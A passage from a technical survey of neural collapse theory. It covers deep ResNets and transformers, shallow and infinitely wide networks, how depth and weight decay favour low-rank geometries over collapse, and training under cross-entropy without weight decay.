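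Most modern networks have residual connections, which add each block's input to its output. A simple block computes x + ReLU(Ax + b), where A is its weight matrix. Súkeník and colleagues analyse ResNets and transformers built from such blocks with LayerNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates and rescales the vector to length √d, where d is the number of coordinates. When a LayerNorm layer comes just before the classifier, weight decay on the classifier alone is enough to limit the logits.

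The penalised loss of such a network has two parts:

[ average loss + (λ/2)‖W‖² ] + (λ/2) Σ_l ‖A_l‖²,

where A_l is the weight matrix of block l. (The penalty leaves out the biases and the input layer.) The bracket is the objective of an unconstrained features model with features of fixed length, and its minimisers are fully collapsed under both cross-entropy and squared loss. The remaining sum is the cost of building the features.

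A one-dimensional version of the problem shows why this cost can vanish. Suppose a network has to turn the input 1 into the value 10, using the same weight x everywhere. A plain chain of m layers computes x^m. Residual blocks with one weight compute (1 + x)^m, and residual blocks with two weights compute (1 + x²)^m. The sums of squared weights are:

| | 10 layers or blocks | 100 layers or blocks |
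|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | 15.8 | 104.7 |
| Residual blocks with one weight | 0.67 | 0.054 |
| Residual blocks with two weights | 5.2 | 4.7 |

In the plain chain, every layer needs a weight near 1 to pass the signal on. A residual block passes the signal on even with a weight of zero, so each block only has to add a small change. With m blocks of one weight each, the weights are of order 1/m and their squares sum to order 1/m.

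For a full ResNet, Súkeník and colleagues construct weights so that each block moves a single training example a step towards its collapsed position, while the ReLU is inactive for all the others. As the number of blocks L grows, the loss added by these weights goes to zero. A global optimum can't have a higher total loss than this construction, so the rest of its loss must be close to the minimum, which forces the features close to collapse. The distance from perfect collapse shrinks roughly as 1/√L.

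Moving examples one at a time is very inefficient. With 50,000 examples, 64 feature dimensions, λ = 0.005 and a separation margin of 0.1, the bound on its cost drops below 0.01 only with more than 10¹⁵ blocks. An actual optimum would presumably move many examples at once and need far fewer blocks.

The same result holds for transformers. In the construction, the first attention layer gives every distinct context its own representation, and the later blocks do not use attention and behave like a ResNet. The result assumes that identical contexts always have the same label, which is reasonable when classifying film reviews but not when predicting the next word of a text.

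### One or two layers per block

The residual blocks in real ResNets and transformers usually contain two weight matrices, and their total weight decay penalty doesn't vanish with depth, as the table shows. A small change to the features needs both matrices, so its size is at most proportional to the sum of their squared norms. Halving the change therefore halves the penalty, whereas with one matrix the penalty would fall to a quarter.

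Near the collapsed solution, this difference determines whether moving all the way to collapse lowers the regularised loss. If the features are a distance e from collapse, the unregularised loss is higher by (a/2)e². With two-layer blocks, closing that distance increases the weight decay penalty by about bλe, where a and b are positive constants. Once e is below 2bλ/a, closing the remaining distance increases the penalty by more than it reduces the loss, however many blocks there are. With one-layer blocks, the penalty increases by an amount of order λe²/L, which is always smaller than the reduction in loss if the network is deep enough.

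For two-layer blocks, Súkeník and colleagues prove collapse only if the decay on the blocks goes to zero faster than 1/log L and the decay on the classifier stays fixed. They argue, without a full proof, that collapse fails for some datasets if the decay stays constant. It also fails if the decay shrinks equally in all layers, because a weaker penalty on the classifier also reduces the benefit of collapse. Ordinary training applies one decay strength to most or all weight matrices. In networks with two-layer blocks, weight decay on the blocks is an obstacle to perfect collapse because it penalises the weights that would produce it.

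Their experiments used cross-entropy and depths from 2 to 34 blocks, with five seeds and 5,000 epochs per setting. For one-layer blocks with a constant decay of 0.005, the collapse metrics improved with depth on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the IMDB film reviews. For two-layer blocks on MNIST, the metrics improved with depth when the decay was 0.005 divided by the depth, but hardly changed when the decay was fixed at 0.0025. This agrees with the theory, although scaling the decay this way gave deeper networks weaker decay, which makes the effects of depth and decay hard to separate.

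The theorems describe global optima and do not establish whether training finds them. Gradient descent produced the predicted trend with depth in these experiments, but some language runs were unstable, and the paper reports only those that converged. The results also depend on the residual connections, because in deep models without them the same penalty can favour a different geometry.

### Shallow networks and the data

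Shallow networks are simple enough that researchers can prove exactly when the inputs permit collapse. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* considers a two-layer ReLU network without biases and penalises its features directly. The network's objective is then that of the unconstrained features model, restricted to features that the network can produce. A collapsed global minimum therefore exists exactly when the network can produce the collapsed features from its inputs.

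With ReLU features, two class means can be orthogonal only if no neuron is active for both classes. For every class k there must therefore be a vector β_k with

β_k·x = 1 for every input x in class k, and β_k·x ≤ 0 for every other input.

Adding neurons does not help, because each one must satisfy the same condition. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and each class has 5,000 training images. That makes 5,000 equations in 3,072 unknowns, which in general have no solution, so a two-layer network of this kind can't fully collapse on such data.

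If the inputs have at least N dimensions and are linearly independent, a solution always exists. Between these extremes, whether one exists depends on how well the classes are separated. For classes drawn from Gaussian clusters, roughly (K + 1)n/2 input dimensions are enough at any noise level, which is 27,500 for ten classes of 5,000 examples each. If the noise is small compared with the distances between clusters, slightly more than n dimensions are enough.

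A third layer removes the obstacle. As long as no two inputs are parallel, a first layer with random weights and a width of order N log N makes its outputs linearly independent, and the next layer can then collapse them. This proves only that suitable weights exist. Under ordinary weight decay, the penalty on those weights might be too large for them to be optimal, and the paper leaves that case for future work.

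### Two limits of very wide networks

Theorists often study networks in the limit of infinite width, where the outcome depends on how far the weights move during training. In the kernel regime, each weight moves so little that the features barely change from initialisation. Kothapalli and Tirer (2024) study collapse in this regime for two-layer networks in *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?* They express NC1 through the kernel, which gives the inner product of any two examples' feature vectors. The within-class variation, for example, is the average squared length of a feature vector minus the average inner product within a class.

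They compare the kernel of a randomly initialised network with the neural tangent kernel, which describes training in this regime. For Gaussian data of any dimension, the features represented by the tangent kernel are no more collapsed than those represented by the initial kernel. This is consistent with the proof by Jacot and colleagues, which divides training into two phases and analyses the first, the fitting phase, with tools from the kernel regime. The features change enough to collapse only in the later phase, under the influence of weight decay.

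Kothapalli and Tirer also tested a kernel that adapts to the training data. It gave lower NC1 and followed real shallow networks reasonably well on linearly separable data, but it could fail on higher-dimensional data whose classes were unequal and not linearly separable.

In the mean-field regime, by contrast, the weights of an infinitely wide layer move substantially. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, study a three-layer network in this regime, with squared loss, an L2 penalty and random noise added to the training of the lower layers. The features are an average over neurons,

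h(x) = E[ a σ(u·x) ],

where u holds a neuron's incoming weights, a its outgoing weights, and σ is a smooth, bounded activation function. The logits are γWh(x) for a constant γ.

At a stationary point, the penalty on a neuron's outgoing weights has to cancel the gradient of the loss. That gradient reaches a through the classifier, so it is always a combination of classifier rows. Apart from a noise term that averages out, a must then be such a combination too. The features, as averages of these vectors, have no component that the classifier ignores. If the fit is also good,

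H ≈ (1/γ) W⁺Y,

which is the same collapsed matrix that Jacot and colleagues obtain, but this time without assuming balance.

In fact, the stationary points in this model are never balanced. With decay strength λ_ρ on the lower layers, λ_W on the classifier and noise of strength 1/β, they satisfy

λ_ρ E[aaᵀ] − λ_W WᵀW = (1/β) I.

Wu and Mondelli confirmed in experiments that NC1 can occur without balance. They grouped the MNIST digits into three classes, froze the classifier at its initial values and trained the rest of the network with a weight decay of 0.0001. NC1 fell to a low value, but the final imbalance was between 0.59 and 0.85, on a scale where 0 means the two matrices are proportional. Runs on three groups of CIFAR-100 classes, using features from a pretrained ResNet50, also collapsed without becoming balanced.

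NC1 therefore does not require balance, though balance is one way to reach it. In this proof, weight decay produces NC1 by removing any part of the outgoing weights that the loss gradient does not maintain. But the guarantee depends heavily on the decay strength. The bound on the squared feature error contains the squared gradient norm divided by λ_ρ⁴, so if the decay is halved, the gradient norm must be four times smaller to keep this term the same.

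Wu and Mondelli also prove that noisy gradient flow eventually reaches points with small NC1 if γ is large enough. The result requires very weak weight decay, at most of order N⁻⁶ before counting constants that also depend on N, and correspondingly long training.

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) proves a result for two-layer ReLU networks trained without weight decay. It assumes that inputs of the same class always have a positive cosine and inputs of different classes a negative one. Starting from small, balanced weights, gradient flow on cross-entropy then sends all features of a class to a single direction, and the directions of different classes become orthogonal. The result is weaker than NC1 because the features keep different lengths, which one hidden layer is not flexible enough to equalise. The proof also relies on its assumption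 about the data for much of what the other proofs get from weight decay and depth.

### The proofs side by side

In the table, orthogonal class means count as NC2, and "all weights" excludes biases.

| Result | Network | Loss and penalty | Main assumptions | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacot and colleagues, gradient descent | Deep, ending in at least two linear layers | Squared loss, L2 on all weights | First layer at least N wide, later widths never increasing, smooth activation, suitable initial weights, tiny steps | NC1 |
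| Jacot and colleagues, global minima | Same, with a deep linear head | Squared loss, small L2 on all weights | Non-linear layers can output the labels | NC1; NC2 and NC3 as the head deepens |
| Súkeník and colleagues, one-layer blocks | ResNet or transformer with LayerNorm | Cross-entropy or squared loss, fixed L2 on blocks and classifier | Global optima, depth going to infinity, one label per distinct input | NC1, NC2 and NC3 in the limit |
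| Súkeník and colleagues, two-layer blocks | Same | Same losses, L2 fixed on the classifier but vanishing on the blocks | Same | NC1, NC2 and NC3 in the limit |
| *Beyond Unconstrained Features* | ReLU network with two or three layers | Cross-entropy or squared loss, L2 on features and classifier | Global minima; separable data with enough input dimensions, or a very wide first of three layers | NC1, NC2 and NC3 |
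| Kothapalli and Tirer | Two layers, kernel regime | Squared loss | Gaussian data, infinite width | No more NC1 than at initialisation |
| Wu and Mondelli | Three layers, mean-field regime | Squared loss, L2 on all weights plus noise | Smooth bounded activation, very weak decay, long training | NC1 |
| Min and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU network | Cross-entropy or logistic loss, no penalty | Positive cosines within classes and negative ones between them, small balanced initial weights | Directions only: one per class, orthogonal between classes, classifier aligned after centring |

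## Why the same penalty can favour fewer dimensions in deeper models

Without residual connections, every layer's matrix multiplies the whole signal, and this changes which solution an L2 penalty makes cheapest. Researchers study the effect in the deep unconstrained features model, which keeps several of a network's last layers and treats only the features entering them as free variables. Call these free features H₁ and the weight matrices above them W₁ to W_L, where W_L is the classifier. With linear layers, the logits are

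Z = W_L ⋯ W₁H₁,

and the objective is

average loss + (λ/2)( ‖H₁‖² + ‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖² ).

With L = 1, this is the unconstrained features model. Other versions put a ReLU between the layers. Deep neural collapse means that NC1, NC2 and NC3 hold at all of these layers, not just the last.

### From the nuclear norm to the rank

Suppose first that every factor is a single number and that the product has to equal σ. As with two factors, the sum of the squares is smallest when they are all equal, which makes it (L + 1)σ^(2/(L+1)). For matrices, the same trade-off applies to each singular value of the logits, so the smallest sum of squared norms that can produce Z is

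(L + 1) Σ_i σ_i^(2/(L+1)).

With L = 1 the exponent is 1, and the sum is the nuclear norm. With more layers the exponent drops below 1, and the sum is a power of a Schatten quasi-norm. A matrix with one singular value of 4 and a matrix with two singular values of 2 both have a sum of 4 when L = 1. For L = 3 the sums are 2 and 2.83, and for L = 9 they are 1.32 and 2.30. As L grows, the contribution of each non-zero singular value approaches 1 whatever its size, so the sum approaches the rank. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) use this argument in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias* to explain why the penalty in deep models favours solutions with fewer dimensions than neural collapse.

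Low rank helps only if the network can still fit its labels, and a low-rank network with linear layers can't do so under squared loss. As in the one-layer model, the trade-off between fit and penalty is the same for all K equal singular values of the label matrix. Unless the penalty is strong enough to make zero the best value, all K stay equal and collapse remains optimal at any depth. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues on deep linear heads also assumes squared loss, so there is no conflict.

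Cross-entropy allows the logits more freedom, because scaling up any logit matrix in which the correct class scores highest brings the loss close to zero. A ReLU also allows more freedom, because it can raise the rank of the features just before the classifier.

### Pairing the classes under cross-entropy

In *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, Garrod and Keating (2024) found a simple competitor to collapse in the linear model that groups the classes into pairs. An example gets logit 1 for its own class, −1 for the partner class and 0 for the rest. The correct logit exceeds every other logit by at least 1, as it does under a simplex frame scaled to a gap of 1, but the logit matrix has rank K/2 instead of K − 1.

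With one example per class, collapse has K − 1 singular values of 1, and pairing has K/2 singular values of 2. The table below gives the sums Σσ^(2/(L+1)) for ten classes. The last column is for class means at the corners of a regular polygon, also scaled so that the smallest gap is 1.

| L | Collapse (rank 9) | Five pairs (rank 5) | Polygon (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
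| 3 | 9 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 5.7 | 3.6 |

Collapse has the lowest penalty with one layer, pairing has a lower penalty than collapse from two layers on, and the polygon has a lower penalty than both at five layers. At equal gaps, pairing also has a slightly lower cross-entropy than collapse, because the partner class's logit is 2 below the correct class's instead of 1. Garrod and Keating prove that, for any positive penalty strength, no collapsed solution is a global minimum when L = 2 and K ≥ 6, or when L ≥ 3 and K ≥ 4.

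They also prove that, with enough layers, any fixed logit geometry of higher rank gives a larger regularised loss than one of minimal rank, which is 2 for more than two classes. If λ falls faster than 1/L as layers are added, all but two singular values of the normalised optimum vanish at least exponentially in L. If λ falls more slowly than 1/L, or stays constant, the optimal logits shrink to zero. A rank-2 solution has a penalty of about λ(L + 1). This second case hardly matters in practice because, with ten classes and λ = 0.0005, that penalty would exceed the loss of random guessing only after about 4,600 layers.

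With a ReLU between the layers, collapse is suboptimal when L = 4 and K ≥ 16, or when L ≥ 5 and K ≥ 10. The proof assumes that a ReLU never makes the average of the class means smaller relative to the differences between them, which held in the experiments.

### Squared loss with ReLU layers

The first result for deep ReLU models was favourable to collapse. Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert (2023), in *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model*, considered two classes, squared loss and any number of layers. They proved that every optimum is collapsed if

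n λ_H λ_W₁ ⋯ λ_W_L < (L − 1)^(L−1) / (2^(L+1) L^(2L)),

and that the optimum is zero if the left side is larger. NC1 holds at all layers, while the other properties can fail at the first. With L = 3, 5,000 examples per class and equal penalties, the condition is λ < 0.016, which ordinary weight decay easily satisfies.

The proof optimises one weight matrix at a time until only the singular values of the features remain. With two classes there are two singular values per layer, and the objective splits into two identical problems, one for each. The solution is unique, so the singular values are equal and the class means are orthogonal. For two layers and any number of classes, Tirer and Bruna had already shown that collapse is optimal, under an extra assumption about how ReLU affects the nuclear norm.

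With more than two classes and more than two layers, collapse can stop being optimal. Súkeník and colleagues (2024) prove that it is not optimal for L = 3 with at least ten classes, or for L ≥ 4 with at least six, provided every layer is at least K wide. Numerical searches suggest that collapse is already suboptimal for L = 3 with seven classes and for L ≥ 4 with three.

The competing solution comes from graph theory. With ten classes, each class gets a different pair of numbers from 1 to 5. In the intermediate layers, its mean has equal positive entries in those two coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The ten class means therefore fit into five dimensions, and ReLU leaves them unchanged because they have no negative entries.

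The classifier needs ten dimensions to reproduce one-hot labels, and it gets them from the last ReLU. The layer before this ReLU has one neuron for each of the ten pairs. Each neuron gives weight −1 to the two numbers in its pair and +1 to the other three. Up to scale, its output is −2 for the class labelled with that pair, 0 for a class that shares one number with it, and 2 for a class that shares none. ReLU sets the −2 to 0, which raises the rank of the outputs across classes from 5 to 10.

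The last-layer geometry follows from this description. Each class activates three neurons. Two classes share one active neuron if their labels have a number in common, and none if their labels are disjoint. After centring, the cosines between class means are −0.43 for the 15 disjoint pairs and 0.05 for the other 30. In a simplex frame, all 45 cosines would be −0.11, so NC2 fails even in the last layer, which is the layer Papyan and colleagues measured.

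As the number of classes K grows, the ratio of this construction's loss to that of collapse is at most of order K^((3−L)/(2(L+1))). For L = 5, this is K^(−1/6). For L = 3, the exponent is zero and the bound is uninformative, though the numerical comparison already showed a large gap when there were many classes.

### Features within a class still collapse

Low rank conflicts with NC2 but not with NC1, since shrinking each class to a point cannot increase the number of dimensions. Súkeník and colleagues prove that NC1 holds at the last layer of every optimum of their ReLU model. Suppose that, at an optimum, the features entering the classifier differed between two examples of a class. Because the loss and the feature penalty add up over examples, we could give every example of that class the free features of either one, keep the weights, and still have an optimal network. The gradient with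 respect to the classifier would have to be zero in both resulting networks, which is possible only if the features entering the classifier are the same.

For the earlier layers, they prove an approximate version, in which the variation within classes goes to zero as a smoothed activation approaches ReLU. Whether exact NC1 is strictly optimal in all layers remains open, but none of their experiments converged to a solution without it.

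### Which geometry training finds

Súkeník and colleagues trained the model itself with L = 4, ten classes and λ = 0.004. In ten runs, the intermediate layers had ranks from 5 to 8, whereas collapse would give rank 10. The final loss was lower than that of collapse, and a few runs converged exactly to the graph construction.

They then attached fully connected ReLU heads to a ResNet20. With a four-layer head on CIFAR-10 and penalties only on the head and the features entering it, five runs gave ranks of 5 or 6. With a five-layer head and ordinary weight decay on all weights, the third layer of the head had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on MNIST. One MNIST solution was the graph construction. But the five-layer runs used a decay of 0.08 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on MNIST, 160 and 80 times the value Papyan and colleagues used on those datasets. On CIFAR-10, the class means lost rank only when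 the decay was high.

In the model, stronger decay lowered the rank, and wider layers made collapse more likely. Training sometimes ended in collapse under very weak decay, but never under very strong decay. Since the low-rank solutions have lower loss than collapsed ones, the wider models often ended with a higher loss than the narrow ones.

Garrod and Keating saw the same pattern in ten runs per setting of the linear model with L = 2. Collapse was unlikely in narrow models, became more likely as width grew, and tended to be more frequent under weaker penalties. Some runs ended between the two geometries, with a few classes in a smaller simplex frame and the rest in pairs. When they put a three-layer linear head on a ResNet20 and penalised its input features directly, four singular values were above 10⁻⁶ on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10. These network results show that low-rank solutions occur,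 but they are single runs at high penalty strengths and cannot establish how common such solutions are.

Garrod and Keating examined the loss around the suboptimal geometry to explain why training so often finds it. When the penalty is weak, some collapsed solutions are stationary points where the loss does not curve downwards in any direction, so training can settle there. The one-layer model has no suboptimal points of this kind.

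Width affects how many such solutions there are. Many settings of the weights produce the same logits, because each hidden layer can be rotated as long as its neighbours compensate. A collapsed solution uses K − 1 dimensions per layer, so it has more directions to rotate than a solution of lower rank r. As the layers get wider, the ratio of the two families' dimensions rises towards (K − 1)/r, which is 1.8 when collapse is compared with five pairs. This is only a heuristic, since training need not reach the larger family more often. Garrod and Keating also compared how flat the loss is around collapse and pairing. As the penalty vanishes, the ratio of the two flatness measures approaches a constant, so flatness alone does not seem to explain the preference.

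### Low rank can also mean rank K

Some papers use "low rank" for a weight matrix of rank at most K, which is small compared with a layer of several hundred neurons. Collapse satisfies this, so here the two properties support each other. Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, prove a bound for nonlinear networks at any stationary point of the penalised loss:

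distance from W_l to the nearest matrix of rank at most K ≤ (M/λ) × V.

V measures how far the features of an earlier layer (and their labels) are from forming K tight clusters, and M depends on the curvature of the loss gradient.

At a stationary point, W_l is proportional to the loss gradient with respect to W_l, and each training example contributes a matrix of rank one to that gradient. If the examples entering a layer have only K distinct feature vectors, one for each class, the gradient, and therefore W_l, has rank at most K. The factor 1/λ in the bound suggests that stronger decay brings the weights closer to rank K, but the bound doesn't establish this by itself because M also depends on the trained weights. In experiments with four-layer networks on ten Gaussian clusters, the weights got closer to rank 10 as the decay increased or the clusters tightened. Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori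 also derive low-rank bias and matching norms across layers from the stationarity conditions in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*.

Zangrando and colleagues also prove that NC1 at all intermediate layers is optimal for networks that fit their labels exactly, in the limit of weak weight decay. For feedforward networks, the theorem assumes a first layer as wide as the number of training examples, invertible activations (which excludes ReLU) and no penalty on the earliest weights. It also assumes limits on the singular values of the features and that every layer has at least the rank of the labels. Without the rank condition, which excludes the low-rank competitors by assumption, the theorem guarantees only that a minimiser either satisfies NC1 or has some layer of rank below K. The result for residual networks needs neither the singular-value condition nor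 the rank condition.

If all widths equal the number of examples, a path along which the penalty never rises connects almost every exact fit that satisfies the constraints to a collapsed minimum. Gradient descent need not follow that path, so this does not prove that training leads to collapse.

### The same preference without a penalty

It would be natural to blame the L2 penalty for the low-rank bias. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, show that depth is enough. They studied the linear model under cross-entropy and gradient flow with no penalty at all. The weights then grow without limit, and what matters is their direction. Once the loss is low enough, any limiting direction is a stationary point of the following problem: minimise

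‖H₁‖² + ‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖²

subject to every correct logit exceeding every wrong one by at least 1. This is the same sum of squares that weight decay penalises, so the costs in the table apply here too. Collapse is suboptimal for the same values of L and K as with the penalty, although it remains a local minimum.

To see how depth has this effect, scale each of the L + 1 matrices to norm 1. If a balanced solution has r equal singular values, each one is 1/√r in every matrix. Multiplying the matrices gives logits with norm r^(−L/2). For ten classes and L = 3:

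- collapse: 9^(−1.5) ≈ 0.037
- five pairs: 5^(−1.5) ≈ 0.089

For the same weight norms, the logits of the paired solution are 2.4 times as large as those of collapse. Pairing separates the classes less efficiently, since at equal logit norm its smallest gap is only 0.67 times that of collapse. But its larger logits more than make up for this, so the smallest gap is 0.020 for pairing and 0.012 for collapse. With L = 1, collapse has the larger smallest gap, at 0.111 compared with 0.100 for pairing.

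Garrod and colleagues describe this as trading discrimination for confidence. The low-rank solution has larger logits, which lower the training loss, even though its classes are separated by smaller angles.

### The limit of many layers

For large L, the sum in the Schatten formula expands to

rank(Z) + (2/(L + 1)) Σ_i log σ_i + …,

so the first priority is to minimise the rank. Rank 1 is not enough for three or more classes. All logits would then be multiples of one vector, and a class could score highest only if its entry in that vector were the largest or the smallest, which leaves room for two classes. Among rank-2 solutions, the next term favours the smallest product of the two singular values. Garrod and colleagues prove that the best arrangement is a regular polygon with K corners, assuming NC1, equal feature lengths and a symmetric logit matrix without negative eigenvalues. With ten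 classes, neighbouring class means are 36 degrees apart, compared with 96 degrees in a simplex frame. A one-layer model restricted to two feature dimensions has the same optimum, but here the layers can be as wide as we like.

In their experiments with L = 10, they took five runs that had converged to rank 2 for each number of classes K, and found that neighbouring angles were all close to 360/K degrees, as predicted. These runs had a small L2 penalty for the first 200,000 epochs to help them converge, and none for the last 100,000. The runs therefore support the predicted shape, but are not a clean test of training without a penalty.

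### Why wide networks still collapse

Low rank can take hold early in training. For a special initialisation in which only the singular values change, Garrod and colleagues derive how each singular value a of the logits grows while all of them are small. In rescaled units,

da/dt ≈ a^(2L/(L+1)) (1 − a).

With L = 1, the relative growth rate is 1 − a, so smaller singular values catch up with larger ones. With L = 3, the rate is roughly √a, so a singular value four times as large as another grows twice as fast in relative terms, and small initial differences widen.

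Collapse, where all K − 1 singular values are equal, is an unstable direction until the gap between the correct logit and the others exceeds K(L − 1)/(L + 1), converting the paper's threshold into logits. For 16 classes and L = 3, that gap is 8, at which the correct class already has probability 0.995. Beyond the threshold, collapse is stable, but so are some low-rank solutions. With 16 classes and L = 2, if the singular values initially alternate between two sizes, a ratio above 1.49 between them guarantees that training ends in pairs.

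Greater width counteracts this by making the initial differences smaller. At the start, all classes have nearly equal probability, so the loss gradient pushes the logits towards a simplex frame. Random weight matrices distort this push in narrow networks, but in very wide ones their products preserve lengths and angles almost exactly. Garrod and colleagues prove that the logits then first move towards the frame. If the singular values start out nearly equal, they separate slowly, and the logits may pass the threshold before low rank develops. In the model with L = 3 and ten classes, wider layers gave a higher final rank.

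The number of dimensions was measured with the effective rank, which counts singular values but gives less weight to small ones. Ten collapsed classes have an effective rank of 9. At a width of 100, one run of the model ended at 8.9 and another at 4.3, so the same architecture can end up close to neural collapse or in a geometry with fewer dimensions.

To test real networks, Garrod and colleagues trained a ResNet20 with a ReLU head on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using no explicit regularisation and five runs per setting. With a single-layer head, the effective rank was close to 9. It fell as they deepened the head to eight layers, more strongly on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. It generally rose when they widened a three-layer head from 50 to 200 neurons. Across 45 MNIST models, lower effective rank was loosely associated with worse test accuracy.

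These heads are unusual, since a standard ResNet has only one linear layer after its residual blocks. Most networks in Papyan and colleagues' 2020 experiments also had skip connections, and VGG, which has none, showed the weakest collapse. Garrod and colleagues suggest that skip connections may be a main reason collapse is so common in practice. The proof that collapse is optimal in very deep regularised ResNets and transformers supports this, but nobody has yet isolated the effect of skip connections on the low-rank bias during training.

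## Whether collapse needs weight decay at all

Whether collapse needs weight decay depends on the loss. Without weight decay, the weights grow forever under cross-entropy, so only their direction can converge, while under squared loss training stops at whichever exact fit it reaches. If collapse still occurs, it must have a different cause under each loss.

### What cross-entropy selects on its own

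Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks in which multiplying all the weights θ by c multiplies every output by c^L, such as L-layer ReLU networks without biases. The normalised margin γ is the smallest gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one on any training example, divided by ‖θ‖^L. It depends only on the direction of the weights. For a confident network the loss is roughly exp(−γ‖θ‖^L), so at a given weight norm, the direction with the largest margin has the lowest loss.

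Lyu and Li prove that once the summed loss is below log 2, a smoothed version of γ never decreases under gradient flow. They also prove that any direction the weights converge to is a stationary point of the problem of minimising ½‖θ‖² subject to every gap being at least 1. This general result underlies the minimum-norm problem for deep linear models.

The process is slow because the weight norm grows only as (log t)^(1/L). In a convolutional network trained on MNIST at a constant step size, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When Lyu and Li increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached 0.0012 in the same number of epochs, and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) describes the theory as relatively well understood for homogeneous networks, but biases break the scaling rule that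 defines them.

Ji and colleagues applied this result to the unconstrained features model, where the quantity to minimise is ½‖W‖² + ½‖H‖². The nuclear-norm and averaging arguments for penalised solutions apply here too. They reduce the problem to symmetric logits with K−1 singular values of at least √n times the smallest gap, so

smallest gap ≤ (‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) / (2(K−1)√n).

Ji and colleagues prove that equality holds only for collapsed solutions with ‖W‖ = ‖H‖.

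The problem also has stationary points that are not collapsed. Ji and colleagues give an example with four classes in two pairs, the arrangement that can beat collapse in deeper models. With one example per class and a smallest gap of 1, half the sum of squares is 4 for the pairs and 3 for collapse. The loss gradient at the paired solution is parallel to the weights, so gradient flow that starts exactly there lengthens the weights without changing their direction. However, they prove that every such point is a saddle, where some small change at constant norm lowers the loss. They infer that gradient descent avoids these points and that the loss and the training dynamics cause collapse, not regularisation.

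That conclusion is too strong. If gradient flow and cross-entropy are enough to produce collapse in this model, a penalty isn't necessary there. But a penalty favours the same solution, and it may still be the main cause of collapse in a network trained with one. Like the penalised version, this model has the weakness that it measures size by ‖H‖² rather than by the weights that produce the features.

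Ji and colleagues also cite Li and Arora's result that training with weight decay is equivalent to training without it at an exponentially growing step size. The equivalence applies to weights whose overall scale doesn't affect the output, such as those just before a normalisation layer, but not to the classifier.

### A proof of convergence from special starting points

Showing that the other stationary points are saddles does not quite prove that gradient flow ends in collapse, because the flow could still approach one of them. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, close this gap for special starting points. The number of classes must be a power of two, and the singular vectors of the initial logits must come from a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose columns are orthogonal. For four classes, the relevant columns are

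(1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1),

each of which contrasts two classes with the other two.

If the logits are a combination of these contrasts, then the softmax probabilities are too, apart from a constant. Gradient flow therefore never changes the singular vectors, and only the K−1 singular values a_i of the logits move. With balanced layers and rescaled units,

da_i/dt = −a_i ∂F/∂a_i,

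where F is the loss per example, a convex function of the singular values.

Garrod and colleagues measure the distance from collapse by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between equal shares, 1/(K−1) each, and the actual shares a_i/A, where A is the sum of the singular values. They prove that this divergence always decreases and that the logits converge to collapse from any start with all a_i positive. Convexity gives a short way to see the decrease. The divergence falls at a rate of at least

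( F(current logits) − F(collapsed logits with the same A) ) / A,

and collapsed logits have the lowest loss for any given A.

Other measures of distance can be misleading. The sum of squared differences from equal shares decreases steadily with two or four classes, but with eight or more it can increase. In one simulation with eight classes, four singular values started at 1 and three at 0.001. After a brief dip, the sum rose for the rest of the plotted run, even though the logits must eventually collapse.

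Convergence can also be extremely slow. In the example of four classes in two pairs, suppose that the missing singular value is 1% of the size of each of the other two. Once the logits are large, its relative growth rate is about twice theirs, so its ratio to them grows only in proportion to their size. For it to reach half their size, the other two must grow about fiftyfold. If the smallest gap starts at 5, it has to reach about 370, where the loss is around 10⁻¹⁶⁰, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

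Such starts should be uncommon in wide models with small random weights, because the first training steps push their logits towards a simplex frame. The convergence proof doesn't cover random starts, but in simulations with four classes, Garrod and colleagues found that starting from small random weights also led to collapse.

### Balance without decay

Without weight decay, gradient flow keeps the imbalance between two linear layers, WᵀW − HHᵀ, fixed. As Garrod and colleagues note in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, this imbalance shrinks only relative to the layers' growing norms.

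The simplest case is a single example with loss e^(−uw), where u and w are two numbers. Gradient flow gives

du/dt = we^(−uw) and dw/dt = ue^(−uw).

The difference D = u² − w² stays constant, while the product p = uw obeys

dp/dt = (u² + w²)e^(−p) = √(D² + 4p²) e^(−p).

For large p this is about 2pe^(−p), so t ≈ e^p/(2p) and p grows like log t. The relative imbalance is therefore

|u² − w²| / (u² + w²) ≈ |D| / (2 log t).

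This agrees with Lyu and Li's general rate, since for two layers the squared weight norm grows like log t.

With weight decay, D itself shrinks as e^(−2λt), and p settles near log(1/λ). Starting from weights of 3 and 1, the relative imbalance is 0.8. Gradient flow takes a training time of about 1,700 to reduce this to 0.1 with λ = 0.0005, and about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ without decay. At a step size of 0.1, a training time of 1,700 is 17,000 steps, or about 43 epochs on CIFAR-10 at batch size 128.

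The same conservation law limits NC1 in the free-feature model. For any direction a in feature space,

‖Hᵀa‖² − ‖Wa‖²

keeps its initial value. If the features start with variation along a direction that the classifier ignores, that variation never disappears. It only becomes small compared with the class means, whose squared lengths grow like log t. Reducing this contribution to NC1 tenfold can take an increase in training time from 10³ to 10³⁰.

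These rates matter much less for layers that start very small, since they are almost balanced from the outset.

### A ReLU network trained without decay

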